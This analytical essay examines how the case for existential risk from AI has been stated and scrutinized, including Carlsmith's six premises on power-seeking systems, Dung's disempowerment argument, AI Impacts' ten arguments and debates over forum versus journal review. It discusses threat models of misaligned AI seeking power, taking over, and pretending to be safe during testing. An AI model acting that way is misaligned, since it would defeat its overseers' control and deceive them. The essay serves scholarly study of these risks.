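Erhardt posted his own version five days after Bensinger's. It has sixteen steps and uses the idea of a utility function, which scores every possible outcome by how much an agent wants it. Erhardt mainly argues that most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, so an unreliable way of choosing one will most likely produce a hostile one. Developers will use gradient descent, the standard training method, which makes many small adjustments to a model to reduce its errors. This is an unreliable way to give an AI a utility function, so the AI will most likely end up with a hostile one.

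The other steps support these. Resources are limited, so an AI that uses them for its own ends leaves fewer for everyone else. Natural selection, which Erhardt considers similar to gradient descent, favoured reproduction but produced people who want many other things.

Erhardt assumes a powerful AI and does not discuss when AGI will arrive, how quickly it will spread or whether governments might intervene, topics that take up much of Bensinger's argument. He explains explicitly how training goes wrong, whereas Bensinger mostly relies on links for this.

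One step is weak. The fact that most utility functions are hostile doesn't mean that an unreliable process will probably pick a hostile one. That would follow if the process picked more or less at random. Most strings of letters are nonsense, but even a translator who makes many mistakes doesn't produce random ones. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, compares this kind of reasoning to the creationist claim that evolution could never find a working protein because so many proteins don't work. A defender would need to show that gradient descent's errors are large enough, or of a kind, to make a hostile utility function likely, and Erhardt's comparison with natural selection begins to do this. Erhardt warned that not all his arguments were deductively valid and asked readers for better formulations, but the post has no comments.

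Academic philosophers have also put the case into premises. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, defends four substantive ones: AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100 is possible, people will build it if they can, some of it will be misaligned, and misaligned systems will try to take power because power is useful for many goals. So one article can set out an explicit argument for AI risk. But Dung concludes that humanity will permanently lose power this century, Bensinger that AGI will kill everyone within a few years of its invention, and Erhardt that an AI will probably have the wrong utility function. These claims are related, but someone could accept one and reject the other two.

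### Ten arguments, or fewer

AI Impacts, the research project that Grace founded, made no attempt to choose. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) gives each argument a few lines of premises, some counterarguments and, in most cases, the names of people who have discussed it favourably:

1. Competent non-aligned agents: capable AI systems will have goals that conflict with human welfare, and will gain the power to achieve them.
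2. Second species: humans dominate other animals because of superior abilities, so AI with superior abilities will dominate humans.
3. Inferiority: AI will make better decisions than people, who will hand over most decisions and lose control of the future.
4. Speed: events will move too fast for people to make meaningful choices.
5. Human non-alignment: AI will let some people bring about a future that most others would consider catastrophic.
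6. Catastrophic tools: AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands.
7. Powerful black boxes: nobody understands how AI systems work inside, which makes harmful surprises more likely, and more power makes the surprises worse.
8. Multi-agent dynamics: AI will intensify competition, which can lead to results that nobody wants.
9. Large impacts: AI will change society enormously, and large changes generally bring large risks.
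10. Expert opinion: the typical member of several relevant expert groups puts the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at somewhere between 0.4 and 5 percent.

According to a footnote, the arguments often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and some describe the same catastrophe using different concepts. The first three overlap most. In each, AI systems that are more capable than people end up in charge, and a dependable method of alignment would weaken all three. It would do little to weaken the arguments from catastrophic tools and human non-alignment, where the danger comes from AI that does what its users want. The arguments from large impacts and expert opinion don't describe any particular catastrophe. Expert opinion may also add little evidence of its own, since the experts presumably considered some of the other nine arguments when they formed their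 views.

The list contains more than one separate case, but fewer than ten. Some people appear under several headings. Christiano and Cotra have favourably discussed both "competent non-aligned agents" and "inferiority", while Ngo appears under "second species", "inferiority" and "large impacts".

When AI Impacts asked readers which of ten arguments they found compelling, one who was worried about AI replied that none of them explained that worry very well and that the list was incomplete. Asked for a missing reason, the reader gave several, including that children's development suggests an AI could improve itself and that a very persuasive AI could take over institutions. Bensinger's account predicts this kind of answer, since he thinks people's real reasons are varied and hard to draw out. But AI Impacts did fit ten arguments, with premises and replies, onto one short page.

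### What the disagreement is about

If proponents rely on different arguments, they should also give different reasons in places unconnected to forums. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. Two people checked a sample of 200 chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

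The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared each pessimistic chain of reasoning with each optimistic one to find the premises on which they differed. They also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled something more basic. About 40 percent of the root disagreements concerned cause and effect, about 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent current facts and 11 percent values.

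Yann LeCun has long been sceptical of the danger, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, considers it extreme, yet both regard human extinction as unacceptable and they agree about what present systems can do. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with no developer keeping a lead for long. He also expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that the most complex software ever written would have to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more, because there would be no second try after an extinction.

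Koçak and colleagues trace this dispute to three questions. Will AI improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? Can many well-behaved AI systems contain the damage from a bad one? Does the history of countermeasures to new technology apply to disasters from which nobody recovers? Four other disagreements between the two sides depend on the answer to the first question. A text that set out the case on these three questions would give LeCun specific claims to answer, even if it left out other arguments.

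The pessimists gave different arguments. The most common, that a misaligned superintelligence will pursue goals that leave no place for humans, appeared in 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers. The second most common, that technology will outpace human oversight, appeared in 11 chains. Across both sides, the models found 70 different mechanisms, though the number depends on how finely they divided them. Podcast guests also answer the questions they get and don't try to state a complete case. Still, these were spoken interviews, so LessWrong's format can't fully explain why proponents argue in different ways, although some of the guests had learned their arguments on LessWrong.

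### Many reasons in one text

A critic can defeat a deductive argument by refuting one of its premises. A cumulative case combines separate pieces of evidence, so it can survive losing one. Suppose someone initially thinks a conclusion is 10 percent likely, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then find three independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely to turn up if the conclusion is true as if it is false. Each piece triples the odds, so all three raise them to 27 to 9, or 75 percent. If a critic discredits one piece, the probability falls to 50 percent, which is still well above the original 10 percent.

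This calculation assumes that the three pieces of evidence are independent. If they are the same fact in different words, the odds should triple only once, to 3 to 9, which is 25 percent. This problem came up when AI Impacts polled readers on its ten arguments. One reader wanted to give each argument a number, but the person running the poll thought that asking for such ratios would not work well because the arguments are not independent.

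Proponents have another reason to dislike numbered premises. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for dividing a prediction into many steps, giving each a fairly high probability and multiplying the probabilities. The result can be far too low if people underestimate how likely each later step becomes once the earlier ones have happened. This is a fair warning about the arithmetic, but a writer can give the premises without multiplying probabilities, as Bensinger does.

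A cumulative case can still have a canonical text. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* argued for evolution using evidence from pigeon breeding, the fossil record, the distribution of animals across islands and similarities between embryos. No single line of evidence settled the matter, but critics knew which book to answer. Someone could likewise write a book on AI risk that sets out the various considerations and roughly how much each should count.

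Without a canonical text, even a well-informed reader can't tell whether a weakness in the case is real. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace wrote out a basic version of the argument and listed its gaps, but warned that somebody might already have filled any of them in the "countless writings on this topic that I haven't read". A September 2024 comment in *James Oofou's Shortform* went further and concluded that there were no good reasons to believe in the extreme scenario. The commenter had found cogent overviews of AI safety that didn't predict near-certain extinction, and articles that predicted it without being rigorous, but none that argued for it rigorously. This conclusion is too strong, since good reasons can exist before anyone writes them up well, but a reader who has looked for a rigorous text and not found one can reasonably have some doubt.

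### Moving from one argument to another

A defender with many arguments, like one with many posts, can answer an objection by moving to a different argument. Gyges recommends an essay about this by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*. In Gyges's summary, people seem to believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is compelling than because of any particular argument, and having many arguments is no merit in itself. Gyges adds that believers have not changed their opinions as AI has changed. The early history of the case only partly supports this. Many proponents gave up Bostrom's claim of a sudden jump but kept his conclusion, a pattern that Ngo had found mildly suspicious.

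*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a post by someone who has thought about AI risk since 2008, calls the arguments on both sides bad but still considers the pessimists' conclusion likely to be true. It then offers a new argument for that conclusion.

The usual reply is that a disaster is more likely if several independent routes lead to it. Suppose a house has faulty wiring, a leaking gas pipe and a cracked chimney, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of starting a fire this year. The chance of at least one fire is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If the owner repairs the wiring, an inspector can still fairly bring up the gas pipe, because it is a separate hazard.

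Once the wiring is repaired, the inspector should lower the estimate from 27 percent to 19 percent. If it stays at 27 percent, the wiring was never part of the reason for it. The same check works for AI risk if proponents have said beforehand which arguments they rely on and how heavily. Otherwise it is hard to tell an honest defender from an evasive one, so a consolidated text would help proponents as much as critics.

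Optimists can use independent routes too. Svarc, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, examines work by Cappelen and colleagues on "survival stories", or ways humanity could avoid destruction by AI. Cappelen and colleagues hold that the difficulties facing each story are "structurally independent" of those facing the others, so one good rebuttal would not answer them all. However, humanity needs only one story to come true. If there were four, and each had an even chance of coming true if the earlier ones failed, the chance of catastrophe would be one in sixteen, or about 6 percent. Svarc suggests that a significant challenge to the optimists would have to show, for each story separately, that high confidence in it is unreasonable.

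Gyges tries to avoid piling up arguments by listing only those that overlap little and whose failure would considerably strengthen the case for doom. Proponents could adopt a similar rule. But sceptics who want a canonical text also need to consolidate their own arguments, since Gyges's list consists mostly of links to blogs. Its largest section is devoted to Beren Millidge, and Gyges writes that he has in effect produced a major work on alignment "scattered across the last few years of blog posts".

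### An argument in the form of an interview

The physicist Michael Nielsen takes AI risk seriously but chose not to write a formal argument for it. His *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) is written as answers to an imaginary interviewer, based on his conversations with many people. He had struggled to write an ordinary essay and decided that essays and papers imply more confidence than most discussions of the subject deserve. He thinks it is a mistake to expect a bulletproof argument on either side, and gives three reasons.

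The most convincing argument would describe a detailed path to extinction, but publishing one could help somebody follow it. A strong enough argument would also change what people do, which might prevent the disaster it predicts. Finally, humans can't describe in detail a path that takes superhuman intelligence to find, so the most worrying paths will be missing from every argument.

These are good reasons to expect the case to stay uncertain, and they would apply equally in a journal, but they don't show that it has to stay unstructured. Chalmers asked for premises and a conclusion, which can be uncertain, and Nielsen comes close to supplying them in the middle of his interview. He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for destroying the world, which a superintelligent system might discover even if it is only a tool with no goals of its own. He lists four hopes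 for avoiding this: that no such recipes exist, that AI can't find them, that safeguards stop people from getting hold of any it finds, and that anyone who gets past the safeguards lacks the will or the means to use them. He strongly doubts all four, and a sceptic can answer him by giving good grounds for any one of them.

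## The view that forums examined the arguments better than journals would have

Some forum writers don't think journals would have served the case for AI risk better. A post appears as soon as its author submits it, anyone can object in public, and the author can reply where every reader can see it. No referee has to agree first that an AI takeover is a respectable subject.

*Publish or Perish*, a LessWrong post, argued in favour of academic publishing. One commenter, who had moved from neuroscience to writing on LessWrong, thought that other fields should copy the Alignment Forum. The commenter wrote that experts discuss journal articles in private but discuss blog posts in the comments, so blog readers get far more analysis in the same time. The commenter considered rigour a separate issue, which the sites could address by using tags to distinguish long, careful work from quick notes.

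Debate on the forums is fast. When Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong in 2012, Yudkowsky posted an equally formal reply about three weeks later. Forum readers can also catch what referees miss. One questioned Müller and Cannon's premise that superintelligent AI "would" be beyond human control. But the contrast with private discussion is weaker than the former neuroscientist suggests, because experts make a lot of their comments on forum posts in shared drafts that the public never sees.

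### Distrust, neglect and exclusion

People have kept away from journals for different reasons, and most of these reasons say little about which venue examines arguments better.

Yudkowsky distrusts the incentives of academic research, and explains why in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the book as a meditation on when it is rational to act as if you know better than the leading experts. Yudkowsky argues that universities hire people who publish in prestigious journals, so researchers send their best work to those journals, which keeps the journals prestigious. A university that ignored prestige would hire weaker candidates. An editor who made an unusual demand, such as independent replication of every result, would lose good papers to rival journals. So even if everyone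 preferred a different system, whoever switched first would be worse off.

His main example is the intravenous nutrition based on soybean oil that hospitals gave some infants, many of whom suffered liver damage or died. Small studies suggested that fish oil was much safer, but the people who could have run a large study had little to gain from doing so.

Academics have similar complaints. *The Misalignment of Incentives in Academic Publishing and Implications for Journal Reform* (Trueblood et al., 2025) argues that researchers publish both to spread knowledge and to establish their credentials, and that these aims often conflict. It also notes that commercial publishers' profit margins approach those of Google and Apple in some years. These are good reasons to distrust what journals reward, but they don't show that forums catch more mistakes. Forum writers also have their own incentives,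 such as votes and a place on the front page.

A more ordinary reason for the lack of journal papers is neglect. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who later became the Singularity Institute's executive director, urged it to submit its work to journals. His post, *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, pointed out that after ten years the institute had published nothing in established peer-reviewed journals. He expected articles to bring it donors, credibility and useful criticism, and to save time. When someone asked why programmers couldn't just tell an AI to maximise human happiness, the institute could offer a short article with references instead of dozens of posts that depended on one another.

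Muehlhauser used Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition to show how much rewriting a journal would require. Yudkowsky imagines someone who chooses box A because they think it contains a diamond, when the diamond is really in box B. He uses "volition" for the sense in which this person wants box B. In terms philosophers already used, the person wants the diamond as an end and box A only as a mistaken means to it. But Yudkowsky also writes of "extrapolating" what people would want if they had grown up closer together, in which case their ends might change. Muehlhauser thought a journal would insist on separating the two ideas, so at least some of the rewriting would have improved the argument as well as its chances of acceptance.

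Yudkowsky asked whether he would then have to write a second essay to explain the ideas to anyone who wanted to understand them. Several readers said no, and Muehlhauser said he found academic philosophy easier to follow than Yudkowsky's paper. Yudkowsky answered that "philosophers are not the actual audience" and that he wanted to reach the general public and competent AGI researchers. Muehlhauser replied that those researchers read journals such as *Minds and Machines*. According to another reply, the institute also had a simpler problem, because only the reply's writer and Carl Shulman could do the work, and the writer was busy with a book.

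Muehlhauser soon posted the opposite case in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He wrote that articles on websites seemed to have drawn more attention and had more influence than their journal versions, that journal articles took a lot of time and money, and that it was easier to influence academics who already knew how to publish. Some readers defended peer review. One said that dealing with referees' criticisms usually turns a pretty good paper into a really good one. The same reader thought referees stopped authors from misdescribing rival positions or citing only convenient work.

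By June 2012 Muehlhauser no longer agreed with either of his posts. He now thought that papers were a poor place to develop ideas but a good way to make them clear. He had recently discussed AI with Yudkowsky, Christiano and a colleague for three hours, and they had covered more than a twenty-page paper could because they shared a lot of background that nobody had written up. But he complained that many paragraphs in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky were ambiguous and that readers had no references to check.

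There is less evidence that journals excluded the work. Muehlhauser's second post mentioned reviewers' bias and journals' dislike of novelty. In 2012 he feared that *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, would reject his paper with Bostrom as too philosophical and too short to answer all the common objections. But he also said that plenty of journals would publish the institute's kind of paper, and that some had. Chalmers and Bostrom had both published in journals by then. Academics also paid attention to some work on the web. One of Muehlhauser's readers had just come across a Rutgers University philosophy dissertation that named three inspirations: John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and a document Yudkowsky put online in 2001. The dissertation discussed Yudkowsky at greater length than Mill or Rawls.

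On this evidence, the arguments were missing from journals more because forum writers often didn't submit them than because journals excluded them. We therefore can't tell how well journals would have examined them.

### What the forums use instead of referees

In LessWrong's annual review, users nominate posts that are at least a year old, write reviews of them and vote, and the site publishes the results. The delay helps readers judge which ideas have lasted after the initial excitement, but it makes the review a poor way to catch mistakes early. Because users vote on each post separately, a post that states one idea memorably can do well even if it contradicts another highly ranked post.

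In 2021 the researchers Shimi, Collman and Perret tried something closer to a journal's process. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, they set out to review posts in depth and learn what peer review for alignment should look like. They asked readers which posts to choose, and several people offered their own. One person thought they should start with the highest-scoring posts, because errors there would mislead the most readers. Another came closest to asking for consolidation, suggesting they review a post that condensed earlier ideas for newcomers so that people could learn to write better summaries of that kind.

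One post they reviewed was by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*. The post described what developers could do with a trillion times more computing power but only the knowledge of 2020. Kokotajlo was working within a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which gave a 50 percent chance that that much computing power would be enough to build transformative AI. If his scenarios persuaded readers to raise that chance to 80 percent, they should, other things being equal, expect transformative AI sooner.

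In the comments on *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, Kokotajlo objected that the reviewers had wrongly taken his argument to rely on a trillionfold increase in compute arriving soon, which he didn't expect. One reviewer admitted to misreading a phrase, but still couldn't see why scenarios that need a trillionfold increase should change anyone's estimate of what a millionfold increase could do. He asked why learning that something can be built for a trillion dollars should make it seem more likely that a million would be enough.

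Kokotajlo replied that once you have ruled out the largest requirements, you should spread their probability over the smaller ones in proportion. Another participant used two coin tosses to show why this can go wrong. If the first coin lands heads, you score 1. If it lands tails, you score 2 when the second coin is heads and 3 when it is tails. The chances of the three scores are 50, 25 and 25 percent. If you then see that the second coin is heads, you can rule out a score of 3. Spreading its 25 percent in proportion would give a 67 percent chance of scoring 1 and a 33 percent chance of scoring 2. But the two coins are independent, so scores of 1 and 2 each have a 50 percent chance. Similarly, evidence that a trillionfold increase would be enough might hardly affect the chance that a much smaller one would. Kokotajlo said that a version of this made a fair amount of sense to him, though he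 still disagreed about how it applied to AI.

This discussion is good evidence for the forums' defenders. It corrected a misreading by the reviewers and found the exact point of dispute, and anyone can check the reasoning. At a journal, the same misreading might have led to a rejection that nobody outside the journal saw. Or it might have led the editor to ask for a clearer paper, whereas on the forum the clarification is in a comment thread under the review of the post.

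LessWrong's team later wanted a regular review for alignment research. A team member's post, *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, lists Rohin Shah and Redwood Research's Buck Shlegeris among the people who had wished for one. Both said they were doubtful. Shah had often found alignment work confused or poorly argued, but didn't expect reviewers to do better than the authors. He predicted that they would repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth pursuing instead of checking the details. He gave detailed feedback on papers privately, but making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds.

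Another researcher in the discussion listed reasons colleagues avoid existing peer review. Even a quick review takes four months, few referees know the subject, many put little effort into their reports, and people who never learned to write for machine-learning conferences have bad experiences there. Some colleagues thought avoiding it did no harm, since alignment researchers already asked one another for comments. The researcher doubted this, because criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable and takes effort to use, so authors are likely to ask for too little of it.

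Other forum users have urged authors to put their posts on arXiv, where academic search engines will find them and other papers, including those by critics, can cite them. Although arXiv has no referees, its moderators turn some papers away, and one user complained that they take weeks and give no explanation. Two people who turned a conceptual post into a paper estimated that the conversion took 100 to 150 hours, while the original had taken no more than 50. One of them thought that the added text, figures and references improved the work, but that the more scholarly style did not.

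### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gave both sides a new example. The forecast's long technical appendices estimated when AI would be able to take over the work of AI researchers. One method used data from the evaluation organisation METR on how long a task AI can complete. A system has an "80 percent time horizon" of one hour if it succeeds at 80 percent of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. This horizon had been growing exponentially, and the forecasters extended the trend.

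A pseudonymous writer, titotal, examined the model in detail and published a long critique on the forums, calling the timeline models bad in the title. titotal also pointed out that nobody had yet peer-reviewed or replicated METR's report. Cowen called the critique excellent and linked to it under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles". He took it as a reason the forecasters should have submitted their work to a journal, much as he had asked proponents to do in 2023.

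A blogger who defended the forecasters found this baffling. The work was public, a critic had examined it closely, and the forecasters had responded, so it had apparently already received the scrutiny a referee would give it.

One of the blogger's readers replied that peer review is meant to deal with such problems before the public sees the work, and that an independent editor decides whether the authors have done so. The forecasters accepted some of titotal's points, but the reader couldn't find clear reasons why they rejected the others. The reader also argued that fewer people would read the critique than the forecast, and that most of the forecast's audience lacked the time or expertise to check it. They would see pages of supplementary analysis and assume the authors knew what they were doing. The reader added that authors don't have to choose between peer review and open criticism,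 because a journal article can still be criticized openly after publication.

The reader was right that a technical critique on a forum was never going to reach most of the millions of people who saw *AI 2027*. But a year of peer review would have delayed the forecast until the spring of 2026, when part of the period it covered was already over. The forecasters could have paid independent specialists to review the model before release, which would have taken much less time. In any case, the dispute was about when powerful AI would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

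### A new journal for alignment

A group of alignment researchers has since founded a journal that combines features of forums and traditional peer review. Its plan, *An Alignment Journal*, says that traditional journals are slow and often lack knowledge of the alignment literature. It says that forums are very fast but often lack deep expert review except for the most popular work, and that academic institutions give experts no credit for commenting there. The criticism of forums is a notable concession, because several of the journal's editors and advisers write on them.

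The journal's website shows which manuscripts are under review, so researchers can volunteer to review one that interests them, as they would pick a forum post to comment on. Reviewers work anonymously and in private, but the journal publishes their names by default if it accepts the paper. It also intends to pay them. Under one possible scale, a reviewer gets $100 plus $20 a page, twice that for excellent work, and another $100 for each week the review arrives before the four-week deadline. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, submitted two weeks early, would earn $1,200. The reviewer could earn another $300 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public assessment of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work.

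The founders tried a simpler version on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, for about $850 a paper. They had worried that authors and reviewers would argue over the abstracts, but saw very little conflict. A reviewer abstract would help an outsider, who normally learns only that the referees approved the paper.

The journal began by inviting selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. According to *The Alignment Journal* (2026), it seeks claims that would still matter without any particular model or dataset, including theorems, refutations and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". It will accept papers that bring together existing work if they offer real insight, but will usually reject benchmarks, surveys "without deep synthesis", and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

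A careful paper on one premise of the case for AI risk, such as the claim that training will produce systems that seek power, could fit these rules well, but a paper making the whole case would be harder to publish there. The editors are unlikely to review work on governance or the effects of AI on society, and Bensinger's argument, for example, depends partly on whether many developers will build dangerous systems and whether governments will stop them. The journal also wants each paper to be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. Those researchers may not need a restatement of an argument they already accept, even if a sceptic does.

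### Finding errors and combining arguments

Someone can be good at finding errors in posts without trying to combine many posts into an agreed argument. A reader can correct one step of a forecast without having a view on the rest of the case, but anyone writing a synthesis has to decide which arguments matter, remove the ones that duplicate or contradict each other, and persuade people who hold different versions to accept the result.

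Journals mostly leave the second task undone too. Most articles report one result or defend one claim, and referees judge it. They may ask how it relates to earlier papers, but they don't expect the author to reconcile those papers with one another. Review articles and textbooks do more of this, when somebody chooses to write them.

In mathematics, different people have sometimes done the two jobs. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces, on arXiv in 2002 and 2003 and never published it in a journal. A reader discussing Muehlhauser's second post mentioned this to show that correct work doesn't need a journal. Another answered that the proof had since appeared in refereed form, in a book from the American Mathematical Society and an article in the *Asian Journal of Mathematics*. The Clay Mathematics Institute waited until 2010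 to offer Perelman its prize because its rules require a solution to stand unchallenged in published, refereed form for some years.

Unlike mathematicians assessing Perelman's work, alignment researchers do not agree on what the case for AI risk is trying to show or on what would count as showing it. In the discussion about an alignment review, Shah said that you would have to look within a single school of thought to find work that even might be uncontroversial. He had spent about six months in total debating these disagreements and thought the main difficulty was finding approaches that would make progress. MIRI had also published long dialogues between researchers with opposing views, and the LessWrong team member thought these had changed many readers' minds but not really the minds of the researchers debating.

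One participant in the discussion proposed mapping the main disagreements and linking each to every discussion of it. Critics could have used such a map to see who relied on which premise. But the participant worried that it would only show where people's intuitions differed, without explaining why.

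## What became of the texts written to consolidate the case

If forum publishing was the main obstacle, a clear version of the case in an academic venue should have become the text that critics answer. Critics now have explicit versions to answer. Since 2021, people who take the risk seriously have set out the case in a long report, two philosophy articles, a machine-learning paper and a bestselling book, and governments have backed an official survey of the evidence.

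### Carlsmith's six premises

The report is the one Barnett thought of first when he was looking for something to rebut. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote down what he saw as the core argument for worrying about misaligned AI. It concerns systems that combine three abilities. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. In shortened wording, with his probabilities, the argument says that by 2070:

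1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65 percent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40 percent).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent).
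5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Each figure after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true, so a reader can multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The first two premises leave a probability of 52 percent. The third cuts it to about 21 percent, the fourth to 13.5 and the fifth to 5.4. The sixth hardly changes it, leaving a risk of about 5 percent. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises, such as a company deploying a dangerous system by accident.

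Carlsmith gave the third and fifth premises the lowest probabilities. He expected it to be very hard to build an APS system that would never seek power in any situation. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and he found it much harder to judge how difficult that would be. Training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Testing should also expose many faulty systems, unless they pretend to be safe, and he was unsure how often they would. The fifth premise has a low probability because a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than the end of human control.

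He treated these numbers as rough. With low and high estimates for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10 percent, the change that had puzzled Barnett. He didn't change the six original figures, so the report doesn't show which premises he had come to find more likely.

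Carlsmith's argument relies less than Bostrom's on a sudden jump in one system's abilities. Carlsmith also disagreed with Adamczewski's account of how the case had shifted. The basic thought had stayed much the same for him and various people he knew. They thought that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their goals were bad, might have reason to take power from humans. He did not consider a sudden jump essential to this idea.

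Joe Carlsmith made his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* public in April 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, and it appeared on arXiv in June 2022. He also wrote a condensed version, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, for an essay collection from Oxford University Press. The same argument therefore exists as a free report and as a book chapter that academics can comfortably cite.

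### Soares's objection to the multiplication

Soares (2021), a fellow proponent, posted one of the most detailed replies, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, on the Alignment Forum. He called the report clear and well reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent, but he thought the true figure was far higher and partly blamed Carlsmith's method for the lower estimate.

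Soares's complaint is a version of Yudkowsky's warning about the multiple stage fallacy. A writer who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will in practice give each one a probability near 50 percent. Multiplying those probabilities gives about 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent is between these, so Soares worried that it reflected the number of steps more than the actual risk.

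Soares thought the probabilities for later steps should often be extreme. If the first one or two surprising things on a list come true, whoever wrote the list was probably right about something important, and the remaining items become much more likely. Carlsmith had put a three-premise version of the argument in an appendix to guard against this problem. Soares gave its premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. His off-the-cuff figures for the six-premise version came to 69 percent. He took the difference as a sign that he too had set the probabilities for the later steps too low.

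The appendix also had versions in which each premise described a way for humanity to be fine. Carlsmith meant these mainly for readers who give any claim a low probability because scepticism seems virtuous. Soares pointed out that they did not address the multiple stage fallacy, because any one of those ways would be enough for survival. A fair comparison would list things that humanity needs all at once. He suggested at least twenty years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research culture that handles it competently. Someone who gives these 50, 75 and 60 percent gets a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares said these were not his real numbers, but they show how much the result depends on whether survival or catastrophe is the outcome that requires every condition to hold.

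The post prints Carlsmith's answers next to the criticisms. Carlsmith wrote that some predictions do need many separate things to happen, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He said the skill lies in working out how many independent steps an argument has and stating any common cause as a premise. He thought the argument for AI risk had at least two steps, since AI has to arrive and people then have to die of it, and that three was close to the minimum. He also pointed out that humanity might survive without one of Soares's three requirements, so the claim that it needs all of them is uncertain. In an EA Forum discussion, *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he added that refusing to divide a claim into parts can hide how many things must happen for it to be true.

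Soares gives good reason to distrust the product of Carlsmith's probabilities, but a reader who accepts his criticism can keep the premises and raise the later figures. Carlsmith was already considering raising the figure for the fifth premise, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage may well be one where people have lost control.

Soares and Carlsmith could also see from the premises where they disagreed. Soares doubted there would be a useful warning. He thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, and that governments would waste any warning they got, as he believed they had wasted the one from the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a biological weapon before anyone stopped it. He expected such a disaster to lead to research bans and intense international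 cooperation, citing the reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents such as Chernobyl.

Soares did not adopt the argument as his own. He replaced its definition of an APS system with his own broader idea of an AI worth worrying about, one capable of long and deep chains of thought. A reader who shared his pessimism was glad he had replied, because many respected people in the community thought 5 percent was far too low and their view needed representing.

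### Dung's five premises

Dung wanted to fix the lack of a clear target that he had complained about. His article came out in the peer-reviewed journal *AI & Society* in 2024, and he invited sceptics to say which premise they rejected and why. In shortened wording, the argument is:

1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by then, someone will build it.
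3. If someone builds such AI, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If such AI tries, it will succeed by 2100.
6. Therefore, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

The fifth premise is almost true by definition, because Dung counts an AI as capable of something only if it would succeed when it tried. The premise could be false only if the AI tried before 2100 and succeeded afterwards. This strong sense of "capable" makes the first premise harder to defend, and a critic who thinks that people could resist even a very intelligent system should reject that premise.

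The argument is deductively valid, so its conclusion is at least as likely as all five premises being true together. Dung gives no figures, but suppose a reader thinks the first premise is 80 percent likely and gives the later ones 90, 70, 60 and 99 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The product is about 30 percent. The conclusion could also be true if the third premise were false. For example, a small group might order an AI to take over the world, and that AI would be aligned by Dung's definition because it would be doing what its designers wanted. If the reader gives such cases another 5 percent, the total is about 35 percent.

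The bound depends on the probabilities used to calculate it. The true bound is higher than 30 percent if Soares is right that people set the probabilities of later steps too low, and lower if the reader gave the first premise too high a probability.

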